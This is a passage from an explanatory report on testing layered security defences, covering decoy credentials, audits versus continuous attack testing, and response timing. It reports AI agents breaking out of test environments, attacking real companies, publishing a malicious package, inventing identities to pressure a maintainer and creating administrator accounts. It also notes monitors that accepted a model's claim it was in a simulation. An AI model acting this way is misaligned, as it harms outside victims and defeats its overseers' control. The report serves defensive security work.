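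The shop then sets the reviewer to block, makes the database check every login, and moves the filter to another machine. In a new run without the sandbox, the reviewer stops 85 attempts and the credential limit stops the remaining 15. No attempts reach the filter, so its entry is "0 of 0" and nobody knows whether moving it worked. To find out, the tester has to bypass the reviewer too and start with control of the host and a login that opens the database. As the earlier layers improve, testers have to start further inside to test the later ones.

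### Decoy credentials and marked data

A tester who copies real customer records causes the leak that the shop wanted to prevent, so testers can use *decoy credentials* and *marker data* instead. A decoy credential is a password or key that looks genuine but opens nothing, and raises an alert when anyone tries it. Marker data is harmless information containing a unique piece of text that testers can search for afterwards. For example, *Why assumed breach matters*, by the security firm WorkNest, suggests fake personal data as a target.

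Using a different decoy or marker in each place helps show where a breach occurred. If the shop leaves one decoy key in the code repository and another on the host machine, an attempt to use the host key shows that someone got past the sandbox, even if they got no further. Different markers in the database, its backup and the developers' test data show which copy leaked.

Testers should look for the markers on the receiving machine, because a search of outgoing traffic can miss them. In Anthropic's phishing exercise, the malicious prompt instructed Claude to encode the credentials before sending them, which would have hidden any marker from a simple text search. The sender's logs may not help either. Anthropic warns that when a malicious tool result leads an agent to send data out, the log shows only a successful, authorised request.

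The decoys also have to be convincing. Anthropic has seen Claude models work out which benchmark they were running on, so an agent might recognise a password called "fake-password-1" and behave differently. Decoys should have the same format as the data they imitate, and testers should keep a private list of them so that nobody mistakes a leaked decoy for real customer data.

The shop can leave its decoys in place after the test. Employees have no reason to use them, so an alert from a decoy deserves attention. OpenAI is adding "deception-based tripwires" to its research systems, along with automated probes that regularly check whether its controls work. But a decoy detects only intruders who touch it, so a lack of alerts doesn't mean nobody got in.

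### How the results can mislead

A copy of the system is the safest place to remove a layer, but it may differ from the live system. Basiri and colleagues argue that no copy is complete, because simulated users behave differently from real ones and network settings vary. In Rinehart's experiment, the fault was an out-of-sync policy on one team's machines, so a fresh copy built from the standard policy would probably have passed the test.

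The program around an AI agent's model can affect whether an attack succeeds. *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer* (2026) compares three agent programs running the same model with the same malicious skill, or add-on. In one program the model refused every time, while in the other two the attack succeeded in 90% and 95% of attempts. The researchers picked this combination because it showed the largest difference, so it isn't typical. The programs differ, among other things, in how they label incoming content before the model reads it. A team that tests its model in a different program from the one it deploys could therefore get almost the opposite result.

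As a precaution, testers can try drastic removals on a copy of the system, compare the copy's settings with the live ones on the same day, and then confirm the main findings with a smaller change to the live system. Netflix can make a service appear unavailable to a few users while it works for everyone else. Similarly, the shop could exempt one test agent from the reviewer and give that agent only fake data, while the reviewer still checks all the others.

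Results can also look too good because testers must follow rules that an attacker would ignore. A tester whose contract covered only "the sandbox" would not have touched OpenAI's package service. Time limits have a similar effect. Kramarz (2026), in *One breach, please, and make no mistakes*, estimates that AI agents that communicate with each other can do in hours what used to take a team of human testers months. He also expects their attacks, which are now noisy, to become quieter, so detection tests should include slow, careful attacks.

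Some limits on the test are necessary, for example to protect staff from deception. The shop can then give the tester the access that the forbidden step would have gained. For instance, the tester can start with a login for an invented employee instead of tricking a real one into revealing a password. The shop should list everything that remained off limits next to the results, so that nobody assumes an untested route is safe.

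### Tests that cause real harm

Some tests switch off safeguards on purpose and put nothing in their place. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a hacking challenge for agents on a simulated network 122 times, using seven models. The agents had access to the open internet, and the developers' misuse filters were switched off. The runs had no live monitoring built for the test. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in ten of the runs took 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations.

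The most serious of these actions was one agent's attempt to slip harmful code into open-source software. The agent invented several identities to pressure the person who had to approve the change, who refused. AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases avoiding harm had depended on people being alert rather than on a technical barrier.

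Every safeguard that a test removes needs a temporary replacement that doesn't distort the measurement. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes one, a classifier that checks for attempts to escape the test environment or probe it aggressively. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This leaves the model free to show what it can do inside the environment.

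A test that removes containment layers also needs an outer boundary that stays on. The shop can safely switch off its sandbox and filter if the whole test runs on separate machines with no connection to the internet or the real database. The machine that collects the fake records can be inside this boundary too. The outer boundary and its monitor should have their own administrator and credentials, so that a tester who defeats the layers under test gains no control over the boundary or the monitor.

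Before an AI agent starts, somebody has to check that this boundary is closed. In four incidents that Anthropic disclosed, Claude's instructions stated that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open (Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) gives the details). A few attempts to connect from inside the environment would probably have exposed the mistake. Anthropic now asks outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to take precautions, which the shop could adapt as follows:

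1. **Check outbound access before every evaluation.** A person or a script tries each way out from inside the environment, including direct connections, package services and approved addresses. By default, only the connection to the model should work, and the key for it should stay outside the environment.
2. **Let the model try to escape first.** Testers look for weaknesses in the configuration and then ask the model to break out, under close supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. Its instructions are to stop and report if it succeeds.
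3. **Confirm that the task is solvable.** Agents facing an impossible task often look for other routes.
4. **State the limits as instructions.** "You should not access the internet" remains valid if the connection turns out to be open. "You do not have internet access" becomes false, and may lead the model to think that real systems are part of the simulation.
5. **Monitor every run live.** The monitor has a copy of the limits, ends any run that breaks them and alerts a person.

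None of these precautions is enough alone. A connection check that finds no problems can still miss a route that agents later find, as happened at OpenAI in July. Giving agents solvable tasks also helps only partly. In some of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not succeed within the rules, but in others the agent broke the rules even though it had everything it needed.

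Testers also have to clean up afterwards. One of AISI's agents left accounts and instructions online, and later agents found and used them. OpenAI's responders had to remove 22 administrator accounts that its models had created. So after switching a layer back on, the shop should delete every account, key and file that the test produced and cancel the tester's access. Otherwise, the next attacker may start with the access that the shop granted for the test.

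## What checklist audits show and what continuous attack testing adds

Most organisations have auditors, not attackers, check their security. An auditor might well have passed two of the layers that failed in the online shop's test. The AI reviewer's log would show that it had examined every command, and the settings for the agent's login would show permission to open one repository. An auditor could read both and still miss that the commands ran despite the reviewer's alerts, or that the database accepted any login from the shop's own network.

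### How an auditor works

An auditor usually checks both the design and the operation of each control. The design is sound if the control as written would meet the requirement when everyone follows it. To check operation, the auditor samples records from the past months. Suppose the shop requires a second person to approve every new address on the outbound filter's list. The auditor reads the rule, watches an employee add an address, then picks 25 of the year's 400 recorded changes and looks for an approval for each.

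If 20 of the 400 changes had no approval, a sample like this has about a 27% chance of including none of them. A larger sample would reduce that risk, but no sample of recorded changes can include a change that left no record. In the shop's test, the tester added an address by editing the settings on the host machine, without submitting a request for approval.

The payment card industry applies this approach to merchants on a large scale. Its Data Security Standard has 12 requirements, divided into 79 detailed items. Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020), in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, describe how merchants prove that they comply. Every merchant fills in a questionnaire about its own practices and has an outside firm scan its website each quarter. Generally, only merchants with more than a million card transactions a year also need a visit from an auditor, who inspects network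 and database settings, examines software updates and interviews staff.

| | Checklist audit | Continuous adversarial testing |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Does the control exist, and did people follow it? | Can an attacker get past the controls to the asset? |
| Unit tested | One control at a time | A whole route through the system |
| Timing | Usually yearly, using past records | Daily or after each change, on the system as it now runs |
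| Who chooses the cases | The writers of the standard, then the auditor | The tester, who adapts to what the system does |
| Meaning of a pass | The sampled records met the requirement | The attempts made that day failed |

Many checks fall between the two columns. A quarterly scan is fairly frequent but sends much the same probes each time. A yearly break-in exercise has a resourceful attacker, but nobody tests the system for the rest of the year.

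### Certificates for a site full of flaws

Rahaman and colleagues tested the certification process. They built BuggyCart, a working online shop with 35 planted flaws that the card standard forbids. An outside scanner could in principle detect 29 of these, and merchants had to fix 26 of those 29 to pass. The researchers ordered scans from six commercial services, fixed only what each service demanded, and ordered another scan to get the certificate.

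| Service | Yearly price | Approved by the card industry's council | Flaws detected, out of 29 | Flaws left when certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner 1 | $2,995 | Yes | 17 | 18 |
| Scanner 2 | $2,190 | Yes | 21 | 7 |
| Scanner 3 | $804 | No | 7 | 25 |
| Scanner 4 | $495 | Yes | 17 | 18 |
| Scanner 5 | $250 | Yes | 16 | 15 |
| Scanner 6 | $236 | No | 16 | 20 |

All six services certified the site. Even Scanner 2, the strictest, left seven flaws that the rules required the merchant to fix. None of the services detected that the site sent login details without encryption, and none found either of its two SQL injection flaws. Each service sent the site between about 24,000 and 147,000 requests, so they had evidently tried. Scanner 2 also reported an SQL injection flaw that did not exist.

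In other cases, a service detected the flaw but still passed the site. All six services detected that anyone on the internet could connect to the database. The guidelines call for automatic failure in this case, but only two services required a fix.

Scanners 1 and 4 have identical results because Scanner 4 uses Scanner 1's scanning system. A merchant who bought both would not get an independent second check, even though one costs six times as much as the other.

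The researchers then checked 1,203 real websites that took card payments, using a tool that looked for 17 flaws without disrupting the sites. They found at least one must-fix flaw on 86% of them, but the sites were harder to break into than that figure suggests. The most common must-fix flaw, on 63% of sites, was a missing check on scripts loaded from elsewhere, which takes an attacker some effort to exploit. Only 5% had a database port open to the internet. The researchers also had to assume that most of these sites had passed a scan, since banks require one.

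The 2019 study covers scanners, but not auditors who visit in person, whom the researchers could not test without the firms' cooperation. Even so, it covers the kind of certification that most merchants get. Larger companies have had failures too. The US retailer Target lost the details of 40 million payment cards in 2013 while officially compliant, although one case can't show how often audits fail.

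### Break-ins at organisations that had the controls

CISA has published several accounts of long exercises in which its testers attack real organisations. CISA (2023) describes one organisation that had a "mature cyber posture" but never detected the testers, even when they tried to provoke a response. A request for a second login factor did keep the testers out of one sensitive system.

CISA's testers, at first confined to one part of the government organisation's network, later got into the rest through a phishing email. The exercise lasted about eight months, and the testers spent the last three working openly with the defenders. Nobody had noticed them before then, even when a bug in their software produced 8 gigabytes of continuous traffic in one afternoon. The testers found the passwords of two powerful accounts in a file that a former employee had left on a shared drive. Nobody had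 changed those passwords for more than eight years. Neither account was enrolled in the organisation's identity management system, so an auditor sampling accounts from that system would have missed both.

The testers also used the organisation's connection to one of its partners to break into that partner. According to CISA, audits rarely cover such routes, partly because different organisations own the networks and legal agreements limit what anyone may test.

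Security checks had created some of the attack routes. The organisation's vulnerability scanner used a single account to log in to every machine in one part of the network. The testers captured that account's password and gained full control of that part. CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* (2024) describes a different exercise, in which the testers got in through a remote-access tool left behind by an earlier security assessment. A map of what the layers share should therefore include the accounts and tools that auditors and testers use.

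*Water sector passes, government sector fails* (Starks, 2026) describes a CISA report that compares simulated attacks on a government organisation and a water utility. The testers used nearly identical methods and eventually gained full control of both networks. Nobody at the government organisation responded, but staff at the water utility isolated the first three compromised computers after 2, 10 and 20 minutes. The testers could continue there only because the utility's own IT contacts gave them access to another machine.

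Both organisations had monitoring software and analysts to read the alerts, so both could have passed an audit item such as "the organisation monitors its computers for attacks". At the government organisation, thousands of false alarms hid the real ones. *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs* (Paganini, 2026) adds that staff looked at some of the genuine alerts but marked them as false because they could not work out who owned the system concerned. The analysts also had no written procedure for escalating an alert, a gap an auditor would probably have found.

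WaterISAC's *CISA’s Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026), a summary for the water industry, attributes the utility's better result to knowing what normal activity looks like and giving defenders the authority to act, rather than to a bigger budget. This explanation is plausible, but two organisations that volunteered for testing are too few to establish the cause.

Bank regulators have made such exercises part of supervision. Under CBEST, the UK scheme, testers attack a bank's live systems using the methods of criminals or hostile states that could plausibly target it. The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* covers 13 assessments, in which the testers' tactics succeeded 469 times. The report doesn't count the failures, so readers can't calculate a success rate.

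The weaknesses were mostly basic, such as unpatched systems, passwords kept in spreadsheets and helpdesks that did not verify callers. All of these appear on ordinary audit checklists, and American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics* notes that they persist in some of the world's most regulated institutions. The firms had also rated their own ability to gather and use information about threats, and on average they exceeded their targets in every area. These ratings don't contradict the test results, since a bank can be good at tracking criminal groups and bad at storing passwords, but they did not indicate the weaknesses the testers would find.

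Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, regulators select financial firms that must run similar tests on their live systems, normally at least every three years. The European framework TIBER-EU sets out how to run them.

### Four incidents at Anthropic

Anthropic had documented a control and included it in its instructions to the model, but had not implemented it in the system. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review that began on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test. Anthropic searched 141,006 of its test runs in which Claude might have reached the internet. By the next day it had found three incidents in which Claude had broken into real organisations.

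All three happened in hacking exercises built by an outside firm, Irregular. The prompts told Claude it had no internet connection, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left one open without either knowing. A fourth incident, discovered later, had the same cause. *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the model in the fourth incident repeatedly tried to abandon the exercise before it attacked anyone.

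| Model | What it did | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Accidentally made its target unreachable and tried eight times to give up, then took over an outside party's machine and read one person's private information | It used up its budget of tokens (units of text) |
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target, and reached several hundred rows of live data | It recognised that the company was real but did not stop for that reason |
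| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public source of Python software, and used credentials from one of the 15 systems that ran it to enter a security company's systems | PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | It stopped when it concluded that the target was real |

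If an auditor had asked whether these exercises were cut off from the internet, both companies would probably have said yes. The prompts would have supported that answer, but a connection test would have shown it was wrong. Each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, so a person or program watching live would have had time to intervene. But Anthropic admits that it had largely relied on "a single layer of defense", the configuration of the environment, and generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

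An AI agent that helped with the first search for incidents missed a set of runs that might have had internet access. Staff found these runs in August while gathering transcripts for METR, which is investigating the incidents independently. The missed runs included the fourth incident, which had gone unnoticed since January.

Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, including many that had nothing to do with hacking. It first filtered for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, which left 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

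The first search had a similar problem to the auditor's sample of recorded changes. It covered the runs that people thought could reach the internet, but the incidents had happened because people were wrong about which runs could. The second search looked for evidence of access across a much wider collection.

The large search's result still depends on Claude's judgement of 9.2 million transcripts. In a separate test, Anthropic found that new monitors that read a model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because they too accepted the model's argument that it was in a simulation. The search did find that incident again.

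None of the victims alerted Anthropic, and the first two it reached had not noticed the activity. In a letter to the company, the office of US Rep. Casar wrote that nothing in Anthropic's response suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. That criticism seems fair, since Anthropic started looking only after another company's disclosure.

The company's pre-release tests of model behaviour had given no warning either. They had never included a hacking exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and could not be solved within its limits. When Anthropic built one afterwards, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts, and two newer models did so in about 30%. In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to a problem with the models, but in September it concluded that the models had also been reckless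 and had interpreted the evidence in a biased way. Under either explanation, a closed connection would have contained the models.

### How long a fault stays open

The value of frequent testing is easiest to see by calculating how long a regression lasts before anyone finds it. Suppose the shop tests an invariant every T days, and each test has a probability d of finding a given regression. The regression appears at a random moment between two tests, so the next test is on average T/2 days away. If that test misses it, the shop has to wait another T days for the next chance. It takes 1/d tests on average to find the regression, and each test after the first adds T days:

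mean exposure = T/2 + T × (1/d − 1) = T × (1/d − 1/2)

| Frequency of tests | Chance that each test finds the regression | Mean exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Every three years | 90% | 669 days |
| Yearly | 100% | 183 days |
| Yearly | 90% | 223 days |
| Quarterly | 90% | 56 days |
| Daily | 30% | 2.8 days |
| Daily | 1% | 99.5 days |

Even a perfect yearly test leaves a regression open for six months on average. A daily test with at least a 0.5% chance of finding a regression each day finds it sooner, on average, than a yearly test with a 90% chance. So for regressions that both can detect, a crude daily test is far more useful than a careful yearly one.

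The exposure ends only when somebody repairs the fault. CISA's testers told their contacts at the government organisation about the unpatched web server soon after using it to break in, but the organisation took more than two weeks to install the patch. With a two-week delay, the mean exposure under the 30% daily test would rise from about three days to about 17, and even hourly testing could not bring it below 14.

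The formula also assumes that each run of a test has an independent chance of finding the fault. Suppose a daily test finds 30% of planted regressions on its first run. If it has a 30% chance of finding any given regression each day, it will have found 97% of them after ten days, but if it always finds the same 30%, the figure will still be 30%. The shop can tell which kind of test it has by planting several known faults and leaving them in place for ten days of tests.

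If the tester can't detect a flaw at all, d is zero and testing more often won't help. The six scanning services would not have found BuggyCart's SQL injection flaws by scanning every day instead of every quarter, unless somebody improved the scanners. Finding such flaws takes a more varied set of tests, so a slow, thorough test may be worth keeping.

Suppose the shop's daily test always finds 30% of regressions and never finds the rest, while a yearly human tester has a 90% chance each year of finding each of the others. The mean exposure is then about 156 days, and without the yearly tester most regressions would stay open indefinitely. Adding a second daily test that always finds half of what the first misses cuts the mean to about 78 days. Running the first test every hour instead would barely change the 156-day mean.

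Gaps present from the start can last just as long. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic introduced classifiers in May 2025 to block help with biological weapons, but they did not run on its human-feedback platforms until April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access through those platforms and generated about 133 million exchanges. An auditor who checked only whether the classifiers existed would have missed the gap. Daily tests of every route, using a harmless request that the classifiers should block, would probably have revealed it at once.

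It is best to run tests before a change takes effect, because the faults they can detect then cause no exposure. Even an average exposure of 2.8 days can be too long when the attackers are AI agents. OpenAI's agents needed less than two days to get back onto the internet through the rebuilt package service.

### AI agents as testers

Skilled people can't attack every system every day, but AI agents can come much closer. Anthropic has used its models to look for weaknesses in its own sandboxes since it developed Claude Mythos Preview. It is also asking unreleased models to try to escape from the virtual machines it uses for isolation, so that staff can find and patch the flaws. OpenAI is building similar tools for its research environment.

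There are few published results. Anthropic's account from August 2026 doesn't give the number of weaknesses its models found or how many attempts they needed. It does report a related check in which automated monitors read transcripts of recent internal evaluations. In evaluations run inside Anthropic's own sandbox software, the monitors found no case of a model breaking through the boundary to reach forbidden outside resources. They did find various misconfigurations that models had used, but none led to a compromise of systems outside the sandbox. Misconfigurations can reappear with any change, so they are good targets for continuous automated testing.

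The July incidents happened despite this work because Anthropic, as it acknowledges, had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside firms. An AI tester, however capable, cannot find flaws in a system that nobody asks it to attack. Somebody still has to keep the list of systems complete, which is traditional audit work.

When an AI tester fails to get out, the boundary may have held, or the model may have refused to attack it, given up early or not thought of the right approach. So the shop should record what the tester tried as well as whether it got out. It should also use different underlying models for the tester and the AI reviewer, because two copies of the same model may miss the same attacks.

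More frequent tests produce more findings for people to judge, and a daily test adds little if reviewers don't trust its findings. When Anthropic's monitors flagged faulty training environments, human reviewers sometimes dismissed the warnings as false alarms, and the environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

### Where audits do better

Auditors can check a great deal that attack tests miss. Six of BuggyCart's 35 flaws were invisible from outside, including card security codes and administrators' passwords stored as plain text. An auditor with access to the database could find them in minutes. An attacker who had already broken in could find them too, but by then only luck or its other layers of defence could protect the shop. Rahaman and colleagues point out that only an on-site audit can assess some requirements, such as restricting physical access to card data or documenting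 how the company manages its encryption keys.

An auditor also goes through the whole list of controls, including those an attack tester may never reach, since the tester needs only one route in and may stop after finding it. Customers and regulators can compare audit results because auditors measure companies against the same written standard, whereas the outcome of an attack test depends heavily on the testers' skill.

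Audits make somebody accountable. A named firm signs the report, and a merchant without valid certification can lose its account with the bank that handles its card payments. A company can, however, quietly shelve a report from its own attack team.

The law can also make audits compulsory. In July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require annual independent audits of large developers of frontier AI, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The federal guidance on isolating AI models during tests is voluntary, though Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, describes it as the government's most detailed advice on the subject so far. Legislators can also require attack tests, as the EU has done for banks, but they first have to decide who may attack live systems and who pays for any damage.

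A yearly audit would be more useful if the auditor examined the testing as well as the controls. For the shop, this would mean checking that every invariant has a test, that the test ran on schedule and after each change, and that every failure led to a repair and a repeat of the attack. The Bank of England similarly recommends that banks assess whether a fix works in practice, not just install it. The auditor should also find out who can switch a test off or narrow its scope, because tests can regress too, and a script that has stopped running produces no failures.

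The auditor could also ask the shop, on an unannounced day, to plant a harmless known fault, then check whether the daily test finds it.

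## Checking that detection and shutdown are fast enough

Detecting an intruder limits the damage only if somebody then stops the intruder in time, just as guards at a nuclear site have to arrive before intruders get over the fence. Before a real attack, the shop can measure how long an intruder would need to do damage and how long it would take to detect and stop one.

### The timing condition

A response contains a breach if:

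detection time + decision time + stopping time < attack time

| Interval | Starts when | Ends when | What to record in a drill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | The attacker gets past the first layer | An alert reaches a person or program that can act on it | When the tester got in, and when the alert reached someone who could act |
| Decision | That alert arrives | A person or an automatic rule orders a stop | When the order came, and whose approval it needed |
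| Stopping | The order comes | The attacker can no longer do anything | The tester's last successful action |
| Attack | The attacker gets past the first layer | The attacker reaches the boundary stated in the invariant | When a marked record arrives on the outside machine |

Testers can easily stop timing too early. In the small office, the alert arrived on Friday evening and nobody read it until Monday, so detection took more than two days. Cancelling a password may not end the attack, because the attacker may have another login or a program that is still running. After the order to stop, the tester should keep trying every way back in.

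To measure the attack time, the shop needs a separate run in which the tester uses fake data and nobody intervenes. If responders stop the tester after half an hour, nobody learns whether the tester would have got the record out after 40 minutes or four hours.

If nobody notices the tester, the drill counts as a failure. An average over only the detected breaches would leave out the worst cases, such as the government organisation where CISA's testers went unnoticed for months.

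### Why the slowest responses matter most

Suppose the median attack takes two hours. The slowest tenth of the shop's responses take six hours, perhaps because the only person with the right password is asleep, so they would come too late to stop a typical attack. The shop could miss this problem if it checked only its median response time of 40 minutes or its mean of 70 minutes, since both are well below two hours.

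Attack times vary too. In this example, 10% of attacks take 25 minutes, 30% take 90 minutes, 20% take two hours, 30% take five hours and 10% take 12 hours. All these figures are illustrative. If response times and attack times are unrelated, 100 breaches would on average turn out as follows:

| Response time | Breaches | Share of attacks that finish first | Breaches not contained |
|---|---|---|---|
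| 20 minutes | 30 | 0% | 0 |
| 40 minutes | 40 | 10% | 4 |
| 60 minutes | 20 | 10% | 2 |
| 6 hours | 10 | 90% | 9 |
| Total | 100 | | 15 |

The shop fails to contain 15 breaches, and nine of those failures come from the ten slowest responses. Making the other 90 responses twice as fast would halve the median response time to 20 minutes but leave 11 failures. Limiting every response to an hour would leave the median at 40 minutes and reduce the failures to seven.

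The real result could be worse, because attackers can choose when to start. An attacker who struck only when the response would take six hours would succeed nine times out of ten. Slow responses tend to come at predictable times. For example, Darktrace, which sells automatic response, describes a customer that took a few hours to isolate an infected machine, probably because staff were not yet online in the early morning.

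Drills on weekday mornings would miss such cases, and a few drills at random times might too. Five random drills have a 59% chance of missing the slowest tenth of cases entirely. Deliberately choosing bad moments is better. SANS suggests asking whether anyone would be paged within the hour if a slow attack began at 2 a.m. on a Saturday, and the shop can find out by starting a drill then.

### How fast intruders move and how long they stay hidden

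The best-known measure of attack speed is *breakout time*, the time between an intruder's first access and their move to another system. The security company CrowdStrike reported that the average for criminal intrusions in 2025 was 29 minutes and the fastest was 27 seconds (*2026 Global Threat Report*, 2026). The average was 48 minutes in its 2025 report and almost two hours in 2018, according to *AI agents are making security’s breakout-time metric obsolete* (Columbus, 2026).

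Breakout time can't replace the shop's own attack time. An intruder may reach a second machine and still be far from the customer records, or may not need a second machine to get them. CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026) describes a criminal group that tricked its way into a single sign-on account, which opens many online services, and stole data less than five minutes after taking over the account.

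CrowdStrike itself is moving away from the measure. Its old target was to detect an intrusion in one minute, investigate it in ten and fix it within 60. Adam Meyers, a senior vice president, now calls that target "kind of dead". Columbus reports that the company's executives have not agreed on a replacement.

Other intruders stay hidden for months. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that in investigations by Mandiant, Google Cloud's incident-response business, the median time before anyone noticed an intrusion rose from 11 days to 14 in 2025. For espionage, and for North Koreans who get themselves hired as IT staff, the median was 122 days. In almost half of all cases, the organisation first learned of the intrusion from an outside source. For intrusions that stay hidden for months, detection is by far the longest part of the response, so faster decisions would hardly help.

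CrowdStrike and Mandiant both sell response services, so they benefit when customers worry about responding too slowly. CrowdStrike's sample is also limited to attacks it observes, many of them against its own customers, and Mandiant's to incidents serious enough for an investigation. Mandiant's median excludes undiscovered intrusions, so the true figure may be higher. The numbers are good evidence that some attacks take minutes and others last for months, but the shop can't use them to determine how long an attack on its own database would take.

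Most of this speed also predates the widespread use of AI agents. CrowdStrike's chief executive, George Kurtz, described the 27-second breakout as "human speed with better tools". Mandiant attributes the vast majority of successful intrusions in 2025 to ordinary human and organisational failures. Rapid7, another security company, concludes in *Human Operators Still Drive Most of Tracked Cyberattacks* that attackers have adopted AI agents more slowly than the technology would allow.

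But the agents already in use are fast. Amazon's head of security told a conference in September 2026 that an AI agent had completed a full attack on one of the company's decoy systems in 12 minutes and 42 seconds. In an attack on an Argentine healthcare organisation, an agent changed tactics 29 seconds after access controls blocked it. A block that would once have delayed an attacker for an afternoon may now gain defenders less than a minute.

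### Two weeks of work in under ten hours

Unit 42's *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* describes a ransomware attack in which a person set the goals and made the main decisions while AI agents did the rest. Unit 42 is the investigation team of the security company Palo Alto Networks.

The attacker got in through a public API. One agent mapped the company's internal services, and others searched its code for passwords and access tokens. Those passwords and tokens gave access to the system where the company stored its secrets, including the master administrator credentials. The attacker then used the company's automated software build process to steal keys to its cloud accounts, and used those keys to run further steps of the attack on the company's own AI services.

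The attack took less than ten hours, and Unit 42 estimates that people would have needed about two weeks. That makes the attack more than eight times as fast if two weeks means 80 working hours, or more than 33 times as fast if it means working around the clock. Unit 42 doesn't show how it calculated the estimate, and it sells protection against such attacks. The explanation for the speed is still plausible, since the attacker needed no previously unknown flaw and the agents saved time by reading each tool's output and starting the next step at once.

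If every attack in the shop's example became eight times as fast, the shop would fail to contain 82 breaches out of 100 instead of 15. Limiting every response to an hour would prevent only one of those 82 failures. Even a team that always responded in 20 minutes would fail to contain 60 of the 100 breaches.

One control in the Unit 42 case held. The attacker tried to plant hidden access in the files that define the company's cloud systems, but rules against unapproved changes to those files blocked the attempt. As attacks get faster, the case for fixed limits like these over alerts gets stronger, because the limits work without a response.

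The attacker had also set up several ways to return, including login keys, cloud accounts and containers that restarted themselves. If responders close these one at a time, the attacker can use one that is still open to restore the others. Unit 42 therefore recommends an automated procedure that simultaneously revokes credentials, ends sessions, freezes software builds and isolates cloud accounts. The shop should time the whole procedure in a drill, since a test that cancels a single password would underestimate how long it takes to stop an attacker.

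### Who may stop the system

Deciding to shut a system down can take much longer than detecting the breach. On 21 September 2026, attackers used two previously unknown flaws to break into the ticketing system of the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure (DIVD), a volunteer organisation that warns others about security flaws. *AI Agent Chains Zammad Zero-Days To Take Over DIVD Systems in Seconds* (Paganini, 2026) reports that an AI agent gained full control of the server in seconds, stole data and moved on to other services.

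DIVD detected the attack in 19 minutes. It began its response 19 hours later, after working out a containment plan, and took another nine hours to contain the attack. Instant detection would have shortened the total of about 28 hours by roughly 1%. A company with staff on duty should respond faster, because DIVD's volunteers had to assemble in person. If DIVD had published only the total, Columbus could not have told which stage caused the delay.

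Planning ahead would remove much of that delay. Lorica (2026), in *I keep thinking about these 17,600 attempts*, warns that an organisation can understand an attack perfectly and still lose "if revoking credentials requires three approvals and a meeting". He recommends deciding beforehand which actions a program may take automatically and which the security team may take without asking for approval. Kramarz adds that the plan should name who has authority to decide and give them another way to communicate in case the attacker has disrupted the usual channels.

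The shop has good reasons to require two people for changes that weaken a layer, such as adding an address to the outbound filter. But the coding agent is easy to restart, so one person on call should be able to stop it alone, at any hour. Nobody should get into trouble for a reasonable stop that turns out to be unnecessary.

The plan also needs a rule for when nobody answers, because otherwise the system would keep running. The timing condition sets the deadline. If the fastest likely attack takes 25 minutes, and detection and stopping take five minutes each, the decision has to come in less than 15 minutes. The system should therefore pause automatically after ten minutes without an answer.

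A deadline doesn't help if the person who answers the alert makes the wrong decision, as OpenAI's responders did on 27 June when they let the run continue. Drills should therefore include ambiguous alerts and record what people decided as well as how long they took.

### When a program should stop the system by itself

Automatic shutdown removes the wait for a person, but it also acts on false alarms. Let p be the chance that an alert is genuine. An automatic stop is worthwhile if:

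p × loss avoided by not waiting > (1 − p) × cost of an unnecessary stop

Equivalently, p must be greater than the cost of an unnecessary stop divided by the sum of that cost and the loss avoided. Suppose stopping at once avoids an average loss of £10,000 when the alert is genuine. If pausing the coding agent unnecessarily costs £100 in lost work, an automatic pause is worthwhile whenever at least 1% of alerts are genuine. If closing the shop's checkout by mistake costs £30,000, at least 75% of alerts would have to be genuine. These figures are also illustrative, but they show why a program might reasonably pause an agent on a weak signal while a person decides whether to close the checkout.

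Weak signals are too common for a business to shut down at each one. CrowdStrike reports that its threat hunters' systems produce more than 14 million leads a day and that the team sends customers about 36,000 notifications a year, or roughly one for every 140,000 leads. Several leads can belong to one attack, so this ratio is not a false-alarm rate. An attempt to use one of the shop's decoy credentials is a much better trigger for a shutdown.

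Mandiant advises security teams to treat even routine malware alerts as urgent. Criminals who specialise in breaking in often pass their access to a second group, and Kutscher puts the median handoff time at 22 seconds in 2025, down from more than eight hours in 2022. Nobody can investigate an alert in 22 seconds, and paging someone for every alert would soon exhaust the staff. The advice makes more sense if a program cuts the affected laptop off from the network and a person investigates afterwards.

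A mistaken stop does less harm if it is narrow and reversible. For its coding agent, the shop can suspend the credential and freeze the machine, which also preserves evidence. A broader stop is riskier because an attacker who learns what triggers it could set it off to close the shop. If false alarms are frequent, developers who keep losing work may turn the automatic stop off.

### Why an alert is not yet containment

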